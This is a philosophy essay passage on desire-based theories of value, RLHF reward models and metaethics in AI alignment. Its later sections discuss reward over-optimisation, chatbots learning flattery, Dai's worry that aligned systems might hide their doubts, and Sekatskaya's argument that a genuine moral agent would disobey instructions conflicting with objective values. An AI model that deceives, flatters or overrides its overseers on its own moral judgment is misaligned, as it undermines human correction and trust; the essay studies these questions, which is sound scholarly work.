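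In the 1980s, Peter Railton proposed one of the best-known idealised theories. On his account, what is good for a person is what she would want her actual self to want if she had full and vivid knowledge of herself and her circumstances and made no mistakes in reasoning. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids instead.

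The informed self serves here as an adviser rather than a model to copy. Jurjako explains why this matters with an example from Michael Smith. A man has lost so badly at squash that he wants to hit his opponent with the racket. If he were fully rational, he would walk over and shake hands, but in his present state walking over might end in violence, so a good adviser would tell him to leave the court.

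Plato's question applies to Railton's adviser too. If water is good for Lonnie because he is dehydrated, the adviser's wish is only evidence that it is good for him. A desire theorist has to say that water is good for Lonnie because the adviser would want it for him. The two readings agree that Lonnie benefits from water but diverge over adaptive preferences. Losing hope may have changed how Irene would respond to information as well as what she believes. Suppose she could vividly imagine every day of a pilot's working life and would still feel only tired. The desire theorist will conclude that the shop is now better for her. A critic may say that disappointment has made her a poor judge of her own good, but this assumes that her good is independent of what she would want. The desire theorist can reply that what is good for people changes as they change.

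### Parfit's agony argument

Derek Parfit thought that all theories on which our reasons depend on our desires are false, and he called one of his arguments against them decisive. Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, examines this argument, which concerns a person's own future agony. Spelled out a little, it runs:

1. Everyone has a reason now to avoid agony in the future.
2. According to subjectivism, a person has a reason only if it serves some desire that he has now, or would have now after informed deliberation.
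3. A person could have no such desire to avoid his own future agony.
4. So subjectivism implies that this person has no reason to avoid it, and subjectivism is false.

This objection is harder to evade than the complaint that subjectivism can't give everyone a reason to be moral. Many subjectivists accept that not everyone has such a reason, but it is much harder to accept that a man has no reason to take a pill today that would spare him agony next month.

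Parfit thinks the badness of pain depends on how we respond to it. On his view, a sensation counts as agony only if the person who has it dislikes it, and we have no reason to like or dislike sensations as we do. The bad thing is being in the conscious state of having a sensation one dislikes. Parfit thus gives dislikes a role in what has value or disvalue, under a principle that doesn't rest on anyone's attitudes. A subjectivist will naturally ask why she can't say the same about desires.

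Parfit answers that liking isn't a kind of desire. He says that desires can be fulfilled or unfulfilled, unlike dislikes, and that we can desire things in the future but can dislike a sensation only while we are having it. Sobel replies that these contrasts hold at most between likings and some desires, such as the desire not to be in pain. Likings could still be desires of another sort, directed at how a present sensation feels. He adds that liking one sensation more than another seems to be, or at least always to go with, preferring it for how it feels. Roger Crisp offered a counterexample in which someone who has never felt serious pain wants to feel it briefly for its novelty, but doesn't enjoy it. Sobel answers that this person wants the pain because it is new, not because of its intrinsic feel.

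If Sobel is right, likings are the desires a subjectivist should trust most, because nobody is better informed about a sensation than the person having it. This doesn't help much with Irene, because she has never worked at sea and her preference between two whole lives isn't a response to anything she is now feeling.

Timing is a harder problem for the subjectivist. The man with the pill will dislike the agony intensely next month, but he doesn't dislike it yet. Parfit came to put more weight on this point than on the difference between likings and desires. Sobel objects that Parfit defines subjectivism so narrowly that his argument threatens fewer theories than it seems to. A subjectivist who thinks future attitudes give us reasons now can agree that the man should take the pill.

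But Dora's case shows a problem with this reply. If attitudes that a person will have later give her reasons now, Dora's future liking for the shop may already be a reason for her to stay there, even though she will have it only because the system is about to produce it. The subjectivist could count only future likes and dislikes of sensations, and not preferences about careers. She would then need to explain why a future dislike gives a reason to a man who doesn't care about it now, while a future ambition does not.

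Even if the agony argument works, it shows only that present desires don't ground all our reasons. It doesn't show whether the principle that agony counts against things rests on anyone's attitudes. Tanyi (2026), in *Naturalism, Normativity, and Reasons*, quotes Sobel's summary of the core of subjectivism, that "valuers generate value with their valuing". Sobel thinks a subjectivist can also believe that the relation between a reason and an act is irreducibly normative. Such a subjectivist might hold that desires give us reasons and that this would be true whatever anyone thought.

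### Naturalist replies

Jurjako also wants subjectivism to explain what it is for a fact to count in favour of an act. On his account, a fact is a reason for someone to do something if and only if she would be disposed, when rational, to do it on the basis of that fact. This makes people's responses the source of reasons. His notion of rationality is thin, roughly a matter of taking suitable means to one's ends and avoiding self-defeating patterns of thought and desire.

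On this account, the man who ignores next month's agony has a reason to take the pill only if ignoring it is irrational in the thin sense. Jurjako could call this indifference self-defeating, because the man will later wish he had taken the pill. But that gives the later wish priority over the present indifference, and Parfit doubted that a subjectivist could justify this.

In the symposium, Jurjako and his critics spend more time on another of Parfit's objections, the incoherence argument, which is close to Enoch's objection to idealising. Nearly everyone agrees that we should try to learn more about the outcomes before making an important decision. Parfit thought this advice makes sense only if our informed desires are evidence of reasons that the outcomes themselves give us.

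Jurjako replies that the outcomes may have features that give us reasons, but that they do so because of how we would respond to them. On this view, Irene should find out about night watches and pilots' pay because she might care about them, and they matter if she would. Tanyi objects that the subjectivist's thesis then risks becoming true by definition, so that "you have a reason to go to sea" merely restates a fact about what you would want. Jurjako answers that the thesis can state what makes claims about reasons true without saying what the word "reason" means. Tanyi also suggests that the argument may leave a way out, since advice about how to decide and a theory of what makes decisions right serve different purposes, and the advice may not presuppose any particular theory.

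Sun (2026) says in *Why Endorse Response-Dependent Theories?* that he may have a reason to call his mother when she is looking forward to it, but none while she is taking a nap. A realist can accept this, because it may be a necessary truth that anyone in exactly those circumstances has that reason. Jurjako asks why the mother's expectations are a reason for her son and not for a stranger, and answers that her son cares about her. If she had always treated him badly, he might have no reason to call. A realist can accept this too, either because a history of cruelty matters in itself or because there is a fixed principle that we have reason to look after the people we care about.

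Jurjako finds it puzzling that such principles should fit our concerns so neatly. If a principle mentions what people care about, the fit is no coincidence, though he can still ask why the principle is true. In *Précis of the Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View* (2026), he argues that nothing would count in favour of anything without agents who have goals, needs and concerns. That may be so, but a utilitarian also thinks that nothing would be good or bad in a world where nobody could feel anything. Jurjako's observation fits equally well with the view that concerns are among the things that matter and the view that they are what makes anything matter.

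### Preferences in AI alignment

AI alignment aims to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values, and researchers often use preferences to say what those values are. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel 2020) distinguishes six things that a system might follow: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests, and values. Suppose Irene tells the island's system to stop sending her notices about pilots' jobs. The system follows her instruction if it stops. Her intention may be to avoid painful reminders, in which case it should also leave out the harbour news. If she looks up ships every evening, her revealed preferences, which we infer from her behaviour, may favour keeping the notices. Her ideal preferences are those she would have with better information, and her interests concern what is good for her. Moral values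 might require the system to consider the trainee whose place she would take.

Gabriel treats people's choices as evidence, but not as sufficient evidence. He argues that a system can't become ethical just by learning from what people choose or believe, because "people could be mistaken". Someone still has to decide whose behaviour it should learn from and whether to leave out, for example, the behaviour of sociopaths. But he doesn't think that the main task is to find the true moral theory. He wants fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection. Their endorsement seems to make it legitimate to build a system on those principles, much as a patient's consent makes it legitimate to operate. One can accept this and still think that fairness itself doesn't depend on endorsement.

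Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, use the term "preferentist" for a group of four ideas that they find in much of the field:

- People's behaviour is roughly what we would expect if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and AI systems should do so too.
- A system is aligned with one person if it maximises the satisfaction of that person's preferences.
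- A system is aligned with many people if it maximises the satisfaction of their combined preferences.

The first idea on this list treats behaviour as evidence of preferences, not preferences as evidence of value. In a common model, Boltzmann rationality, the probability of a choice *c* is proportional to exp(β × EU(*c*)), where EU is the expected utility of the choice and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If the shop is worth one unit more to Irene than the sea, she chooses it half the time when β is 0, about 73% of the time when β is 1, and about 95% when β is 3. But if we reverse the utilities and make β equal to −3, she also chooses the shop about 95% of the time. So we can't tell from her choices alone whether she reliably picks the option she prefers or the one she doesn't. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that favouring simpler models doesn't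 remove this kind of ambiguity.

The two ideas about alignment treat preference satisfaction as the goal. An engineer can accept either without deciding whether preference satisfaction is itself a value or preferences are the source of value. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject both ideas as accounts of what systems should aim at. They think preferences are not basic, because people construct them from reasons and values, such as Irene's views about courage or family duty. That makes preferences closer to evidence of value. They also point out that it is unclear what aligning a system with a person means when that person's preferences change, as in Dora's case.

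Their alternative is to align each system with standards that suit its social role and that everyone with a stake in it can agree on. This more clearly rules out the island's system, since a good careers adviser doesn't improve the office's figures by talking applicants out of their ambitions. Whether the appeal to agreement makes the standards mind-dependent in a way that undermines their objectivity depends on why agreement matters. If agreement is what makes a standard correct, people's attitudes are its source. If agreement matters because it is unfair to impose standards on people who reasonably reject them, its importance rests on a principle of fairness that may not itself depend on agreement.

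*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) suggests that much of the field hasn't taken a position on these questions. Starting from four influential papers, Smart and colleagues collected 576 that cited them between 2016 and 2024, and closely read the 94 in which values were a central concern. Most of the 94 didn't define values and used preferences as a stand-in for them. This practice seems to assume that preferences are evidence of value, since a stand-in is useful only if it tracks what it stands for. Treating preferences as the whole target tacitly drops that assumption. Smart and colleagues also found that many papers used language models in place of human judges, which adds another step between the data and what people value.

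All these uses assume that a preference exists before anyone asks about it. The philosopher L. A. Paul, who has written about choices that change what we want, has questioned this assumption in connection with an early experiment in which people watched pairs of clips of a simulated robot and picked the one closer to a backflip. Most people already know what a backflip looks like, but people form some preferences only when asked. Someone choosing between two drafts of a speech for her father's funeral may have had no preference until she saw them side by side. If so, her answer can't be evidence of an earlier preference.

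Here a choice looks most like a source of value, since several speeches would have been fine and picking one makes it the right one. A realist can accept this by appealing to a fixed principle that the decision is up to the daughter when the options are about equally good. Dora's case is more worrying, because if the system asks her every week whether she would rather have regular hours or rough seas, she may form a preference by answering, and the wording may influence which one she forms. The council's records would look the same whether she had formed a preference this way or discovered that she liked the shop.

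## Learned reward signals

The island council scored its careers system by counting how many people had the job they most wanted. Developers of large language models, AI systems that produce text, have no such simple count, because nobody can list in advance everything that makes one reply better than another. Instead, they ask people to compare replies. They use these comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which replies people will prefer. Its scores then guide the language model's training.

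### How a reward model learns to score

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne 2026) divides reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) into four steps. First, people rank a language model's outputs. Second, if several people have ranked the same output, the developers combine their rankings. Third, the developers use the results to train a reward model that can score any output. Fourth, they adjust the language model by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, so that it becomes more likely to produce outputs that score highly.

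The method is attractive because people can often judge things they can't do, such as a backflip. Dale and Saad (2024) mention in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* that the simulated robot learned its backflip from about a thousand comparisons.

Suppose Dora asks the council's new chatbot whether she should train as a pilot. Reply A describes the training, the pay and the night watches. Reply B says only that shops are safer. The reward model gives each reply a score, r, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B is:

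> 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the difference is 1 and the probability is about 73%. This is the Boltzmann model of choice again, with β set to 1 and scores in place of expected utilities.

Developers train the network to make the choices people made more probable. The usual penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. With the scores above, the penalty is about 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if she chose B. If 73 out of 100 raters chose A, the average penalty is lowest when A scores about 1 more than B. The network works from features of the text, so it can also score replies that nobody has compared.

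Only differences between scores affect these probabilities. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would fit the raters' choices equally well, so comparisons alone can't show that either reply is good. A rater who thinks both replies are terrible still has to pick one. The 73% figure could also describe either a group in which 73 of 100 people firmly prefer A or one in which everyone wavers and picks A 73% of the time.

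### From a rater's judgment to a system's behaviour

A rater's opinion affects the chatbot through a chain of causes, but one relation in the process is constitutive.

| Link | What happens | Dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment to data | A rater thinks A is better and clicks on it | Causal, though the click counts as a vote for A in virtue of the instructions |
| Data to score | Training adjusts the reward model to fit the clicks | Causal |
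| Score to being high-scoring | A reply counts as high-scoring because the reward model gives it a high number | Constitutive |
| Score to behaviour | Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely | Causal |

After training, the raters can all change their minds without changing any score, just as the mining directors could change theirs without changing the depth of the pit. Training doesn't always require a score, either. Coyne notes that some methods, such as direct preference optimization, train the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

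The first link, between a rater's opinion of the replies and her click, is less reliable than it looks. Lambert points out in *The Nature of Preferences* that a person's preferences may shift as she labels many examples in a row, although developers treat her answers as independent. The time of day may also affect her choice, as can the layout of the screen.

### Whether a score is a mental state

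On most definitions, a moral fact is mind-dependent if it rests on mental facts, so it matters whether a score is a mental fact. Functionalism, which Sekatskaya (2026) applies to AI systems in *Against Coercion*, defines a mental state by its causal role rather than by what it is made of. A functionalist therefore can't rule out that a score is a mental state just because a computer produces it.

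But a score plays a much narrower role than a preference. A preference combines with beliefs to produce action, as when Irene wants to catch the ferry, believes it leaves at six and sets an alarm. The reward model takes in a text and puts out a number, which a training program uses to adjust a different network. The reward model itself does nothing to bring about the replies it scores highly. The number is more like an examiner's mark on a page than the examiner's opinion. The trained language model is a harder case, and Sekatskaya argues that such models may already think in the functionalist's sense.

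Suppose that a score isn't a mental state and that someone holds that a reply is good simply because the reward model scores it highly. On her view, the raters' judgments helped cause the score, but goodness doesn't consist in those judgments or any other mental fact. Her theory is therefore mind-independent according to the Straightforward View and every version of Kinds Matter. Yet it looks like Divine love with the reward model in place of the gods. As Dasgupta said, a point of view need not be mental, and a standard that nobody holds can be just as arbitrary as one that somebody does.

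### Good because it scores highly?

We can ask of this theory, as Plato asked about piety, whether a reply is good because it scores highly or scores highly because it is good. To be high-scoring is simply to get a high number from the reward model, as to be god-loved is simply to be loved by the gods. If being good were the same as being high-scoring, a bad reply could not get a high score.

Suppose the chatbot tells Dora, warmly and confidently, that the harbour authority still takes only men, and the reward model scores this reply 2.5. The reply is false and might keep her out of a career. Someone who thinks that scores make replies good would have to call it good. If developers then retrained the reward model to score it lower, that person would also have to say that the developers were changing what is good, though the developers would naturally say that they were fixing a mistake.

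Developers don't usually treat scores this way. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, prefer the term "reward model" because these networks are targets for optimisation and don't accurately represent human values. The word "value" can obscure this because in reinforcement learning, as Lambert explains, it means a numerical estimate of future reward, while in discussions of alignment it usually means a moral or ethical principle.

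The other answer to Plato's question, that replies score highly because they are good, is often false too. According to Sekatskaya, superficial formatting and apparent confidence often sway raters, so a reply may score highly for its tidy headings. By Wright's test, the score at best tracks which replies are good, and may do so badly.

A reward model's score can be wrong whether or not realism is true. Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, and contrasts the question of which poem is better with the question of who is president. The second question has a right answer, which raters can get wrong. But a reader's liking for a poem may be part of what makes it good, at least for her. In that case, the poem's value depends partly on whether she likes it, not on the score. If the reward model predicts that readers will love a poem and they all hate it, a subjectivist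 will say that the score is wrong.

A score also does little to justify an act. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik highlight the complaint that a system trained by reinforcement learning can't justify its decisions beyond the uninformative "it maximized the reward". They think any sensible description of a moral choice must include some standard for acts and separate the features that matter from those that don't. For someone deciding whether to buy a plane ticket or give the money to Doctors Without Borders, it matters that people are dying for lack of a doctor, but not that the doctors are 179 cm tall on average. A score of 1.2 provides a standard of sorts, but Dora can't learn from it which features make the reply good. By the normative relevance criterion, the reply's accuracy, unlike its score, is a plausible right-maker.

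### When scores rise and outputs get worse

Bad outputs with high scores become more of a problem when a system searches hard for high scores. Suppose the reward model in effect adds a reply's usefulness to a bonus for sounding confident. Reply A gets 1.0 for usefulness and a bonus of 0.2, while reply B gets 0 and 0.2. The bonus does no harm here, because the more useful reply still scores higher. But suppose further training makes available a reply C, which gets 0.4 for usefulness and a bonus of 1.1. A system that picks the highest score will now choose C, because it scores 1.5 to A's 1.2, even though it is less useful.

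Researchers call this over-optimisation. In experiments published in 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton tested when a score stops being a good guide by using one reward model as a "gold" standard in place of human judges. They used its labels to train other, "proxy" reward models, then optimised outputs for the proxies' scores. The gold score rose at first, but with enough optimisation it began to fall while the proxy score was still rising. Lambert and colleagues, who cite these experiments, add that a language model's outputs can keep shifting during reinforcement learning even when the reward model no longer scores them any higher.

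The gold standard was a model, so the experiments show that optimisation can lead away from a chosen target, which may differ from what is valuable. Dale and Saad distinguish the correct goal for a system from the goal its designers intend and the goal they actually specify. If we treat the gold model as the intended goal and a proxy as the specified one, the experiments measured how far these two diverged. They couldn't show whether the gold model's scores were correct. If it had given flattery high scores, a system that satisfied it perfectly would have been very good at flattery.

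Using a panel of people as the gold standard would show how far a score departs from human judgment. Realists and anti-realists disagree about whether human judgment can itself depart from what is good.

### What the score should estimate

Coyne distinguishes three things raters might be doing. They might be applying the developers' standards to cases the developers have no time to judge. They might be giving evidence, either about the output itself or about what their community thinks of it. Or they might have authority to decide how the system should behave. These possibilities partly match the roles of a preference as value, source or evidence, but people can have authority over a chatbot's behaviour without being the source of what is good.

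Suppose again that 73 raters out of 100 preferred reply A. A realist who thinks some replies are better than others whatever anyone thinks can treat these votes as evidence that A is better. If each rater is independently right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 will be right about 98% of the time. Coyne suggests that such reasoning may justify recording only the majority's verdict when the question concerns an objective fact. But the reasoning fails if the raters share a bias. If a confident tone fools most of them, adding more raters will make the wrong answer look better supported. A reward model that predicted these raters perfectly would be a bad one by the realist's standard.

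A relativist who thinks that a community's attitudes determine which replies are acceptable will treat the 27 dissenters' votes as part of what she wants to measure. Coyne accordingly recommends keeping the percentages when the goal is to measure a community's standards. An ideal observer theorist wants the score to estimate how an informed and impartial judge would respond, and asking ordinary raters may be a poor way to find out.

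An expressivist can say that the score should track whether replies are honest and kind, and in saying so she expresses her own standards. She doesn't have to say that the score should estimate anyone's attitudes, and she might correct exactly the same scores as a realist.

So we can't infer a developer's metaethics from her training target. A realist may even want raters to have authority, because she thinks it unfair for a company to decide alone how a widely used system should treat people. Coyne argues that a lone rater has no such authority, and that a group plausibly has it only if the group is representative and developers have agreed to be bound by its decisions. As with agreement on a system's standards, fairness can explain why the group's vote counts without threatening objectivity.

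The readings also differ over what to do when people change their minds. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning assumes stable rewards, whereas people's preferences drift. On the relativist's view, a reward model trained on last year's attitudes goes out of date when the community's attitudes change. On the realist's view, the model needs correcting only if the change reveals something people had missed. If people became more callous, the realist would have a reason to keep the old model.

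In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that more preference data won't settle what people ought to choose, because facts about what they do choose don't determine it. A rater who picks one reply over another might be expressing a deep ethical commitment, following a whim, conforming to other people's opinions or misunderstanding the replies, and the data would be the same in each case.

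This seems too strong. A fever doesn't entail an infection, but it is evidence of one. A follow-up question can also often distinguish a whim from a considered view. Spizzirri is right, though, that someone has to assume a connection between what raters choose and what is good, and that this assumption is normative. Anti-realists who train reward models also need such an assumption, since they have to decide whose attitudes count.

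### Debunked values in the training data

A shared bias would be especially hard to correct if it came from human nature. Street's argument about natural selection raises this possibility. It is one of several evolutionary debunking arguments, which Dale and Saad illustrate with an example adapted from Richard Joyce. In it, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you are no longer justified in holding it.

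If evolution gave us our values the way the pill gave you your belief, then all the raters got their values that way. Their agreement would be poor evidence that they were right, and a reward model trained on their choices would learn whatever mistakes they share.

Anti-realists may seem safe from this problem. We can't debunk the rules of etiquette by explaining where our table manners came from, because our attitudes settle what those rules are. Dale and Saad give two main reasons for doubting that moral anti-realists can reply in the same way:

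- **The theory may be open to debunking.** The claim that moral facts depend on attitudes is usually not supposed to be true because of anyone's attitudes. Evolution might therefore have misled us about it.
- **The theory may let evolutionary evidence count against moral beliefs.** On a simple constructivist view, a moral claim is true if it would survive fully informed reflection. Suppose someone thinks that wasting food is always wrong but would give up this belief if she knew certain facts about evolution. Evidence for those facts is then evidence against her belief.

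The second reason is more convincing. Evolution would clearly favour parents who think they should feed their children, but it is much harder to see why it would favour parents with a particular theory of moral facts. Still, the constructivist is better off than the realist in one respect. On her view, reflection might correct everything evolution got wrong, whereas the realist has to allow that values could survive everybody's reflection and still be mistaken. Neither has much reason to trust a score based on the quick choices of people who have never thought about the question.

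Dale and Saad don't expect ordinary RLHF to help. They think it would be foolhardy to base a high-stakes decision on how an adult with no special training would respond to a debunking argument. They suggest it would be better to train a system to ask a human overseer for approval before any high-stakes action. This would let people catch some of the system's errors, but the overseer has the same evolutionary history as the RLHF raters.

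### Whether capable systems would find the right values unaided

If moral realism is true, a sufficiently capable AI system might discover the moral facts whatever its raters thought. Sekatskaya compares this with mathematics, where a person and an AI system that both reason correctly will reach the same result. She says that realism would give people and AI systems "a decent chance" of agreeing about values, but not certainty, because what the moral truths are and how anyone discovers them are still open questions.

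For a system to act well without our help, it would have to discover the moral facts and be motivated strongly enough to act on them. Moral realism guarantees neither. If anything, it makes discovery harder, because if moral facts are independent of what anyone believes, a capable machine can be wrong about them, just as a whole society can be wrong about discrimination.

Great ability in other subjects might not help an AI system with ethics. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, contrasts the chess computer Deep Blue, which relied on human-designed rules for evaluating positions, with AlphaGo and its successors, which found new Go strategies that professional players later studied. Lu uses the contrast to suggest that AI systems might one day have ethics of their own. But the rules of Go determine who has won, so a system can learn from its mistakes by playing against itself, without relying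 on anyone's opinion, whereas a reward model gives feedback only about what raters would probably prefer.

Lu doesn't count learning from such feedback as moral reflection. If a military drone gets better at avoiding medics in simulated training, it has learned to earn more reward points, and Lu denies that this amounts to revising a moral framework. It is fair to reply that children also start by learning what earns praise and that some later question what they learned, but this shows only that reflection could follow from such training.

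The other assumptions concern motivation. Wei Dai, whom Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy* describes as a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, sets out six possibilities in *Six plausible meta-ethical alternatives*. Somewhat condensed, they are:

1. There are facts about what everyone should value, and most intelligent beings come to share the same preferences by discovering them.
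2. There are such facts, but they motivate only part of a being's mind, and that part lacks full control over what the being does.
3. There are no such facts, but there are facts about how to turn emotions and vague intuitions into preferences.
4. There are no facts of either kind, but each person's reflection leads to a stable set of values.
5. Even one person's reflection can lead to different values, depending perhaps on whether she had a cup of coffee first.
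6. There are no normative facts at all, including facts about what is rational.

Only the first view supports the hope that capable systems will find the right values and act on them. The second view is just as realist, but it implies that a chatbot can know a flattering reply will mislead Dora and still give it, because training has made flattery more likely.

A system that found the right values and acted on them might also disappoint its developers. Sekatskaya argues that a genuine moral agent would be obliged to disobey its instructions if it discovered that they conflicted with objective values.

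Dai makes a related argument in *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*. He thinks a competent thinker should be uncertain about what values are, because philosophers haven't settled the question. Such a system would take seriously the possibility that moral realism is true and that morality sometimes requires it to act against human wishes, so it couldn't be sure that it was right to align itself with those wishes. Dai fears that alignment training would suppress these doubts. The system might adopt strong anti-realism, or say it is uncertain about metaethics without applying that uncertainty to its own values. It might also learn to hide its doubts.

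Dai doesn't report any experiments, but his worry fits what we know about reward models. If raters dislike replies in which a chatbot wonders whether it ought to serve people, those replies will get low scores however good their arguments are. If training then led the chatbot to tell Dora that morality is subjective, or to defend realism, she would learn something about its raters but very little about morality.

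The conflict may be less severe than Dai suggests. A trustee can doubt that the heirs deserve their money and still have good reason to carry out the will. Similarly, a system that is unsure whether moral realism is true could still conclude that people should be able to correct the system in the meantime. Dai thinks allowing this correction becomes hard to justify if the system is wiser than the people correcting it. One commenter on his post proposes having some systems do philosophy and others carry out instructions, but isn't sure that this would remove the conflict.

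### If a system had experiences

Scores can be used to train AI systems even if no AI system ever feels anything. But suppose a future chatbot suffers whenever one of its replies gets a low score. Dale and Saad mention but set aside the possibility that some AI systems are moral patients, meaning that they matter morally for their own sake. Aligning such systems might violate their rights or harm their welfare.

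The chatbot's suffering would be a right-maker. It would count against training the chatbot in this way, much as the dog's pain counts against the kick. The principle that suffering counts might hold regardless of what the developers, the raters or the chatbot thought about it.

The reward function, by contrast, would help to cause the suffering by determining which replies get low scores, but it wouldn't explain why suffering matters. Suppose the chatbot suffers when it tells Dora the truth about the harbour authority, because raters preferred a more soothing answer. Its suffering is a reason to change the scoring or stop the training, but it doesn't make the soothing answer true or the low score deserved. If the developers reversed the scores, the chatbot would instead suffer when it lied. Its suffering would matter as much as before, and Dora would have the same claim to an honest answer.

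The raters might be poor judges of whether the chatbot's suffering matters. Dale and Saad imagine that people are biased against digital minds only because of our ancestors' opportunities for cooperation. A reward model trained on such people's choices might score "I can't suffer" higher than an accurate report of suffering, and the chatbot could learn to deny its pain while still feeling it.
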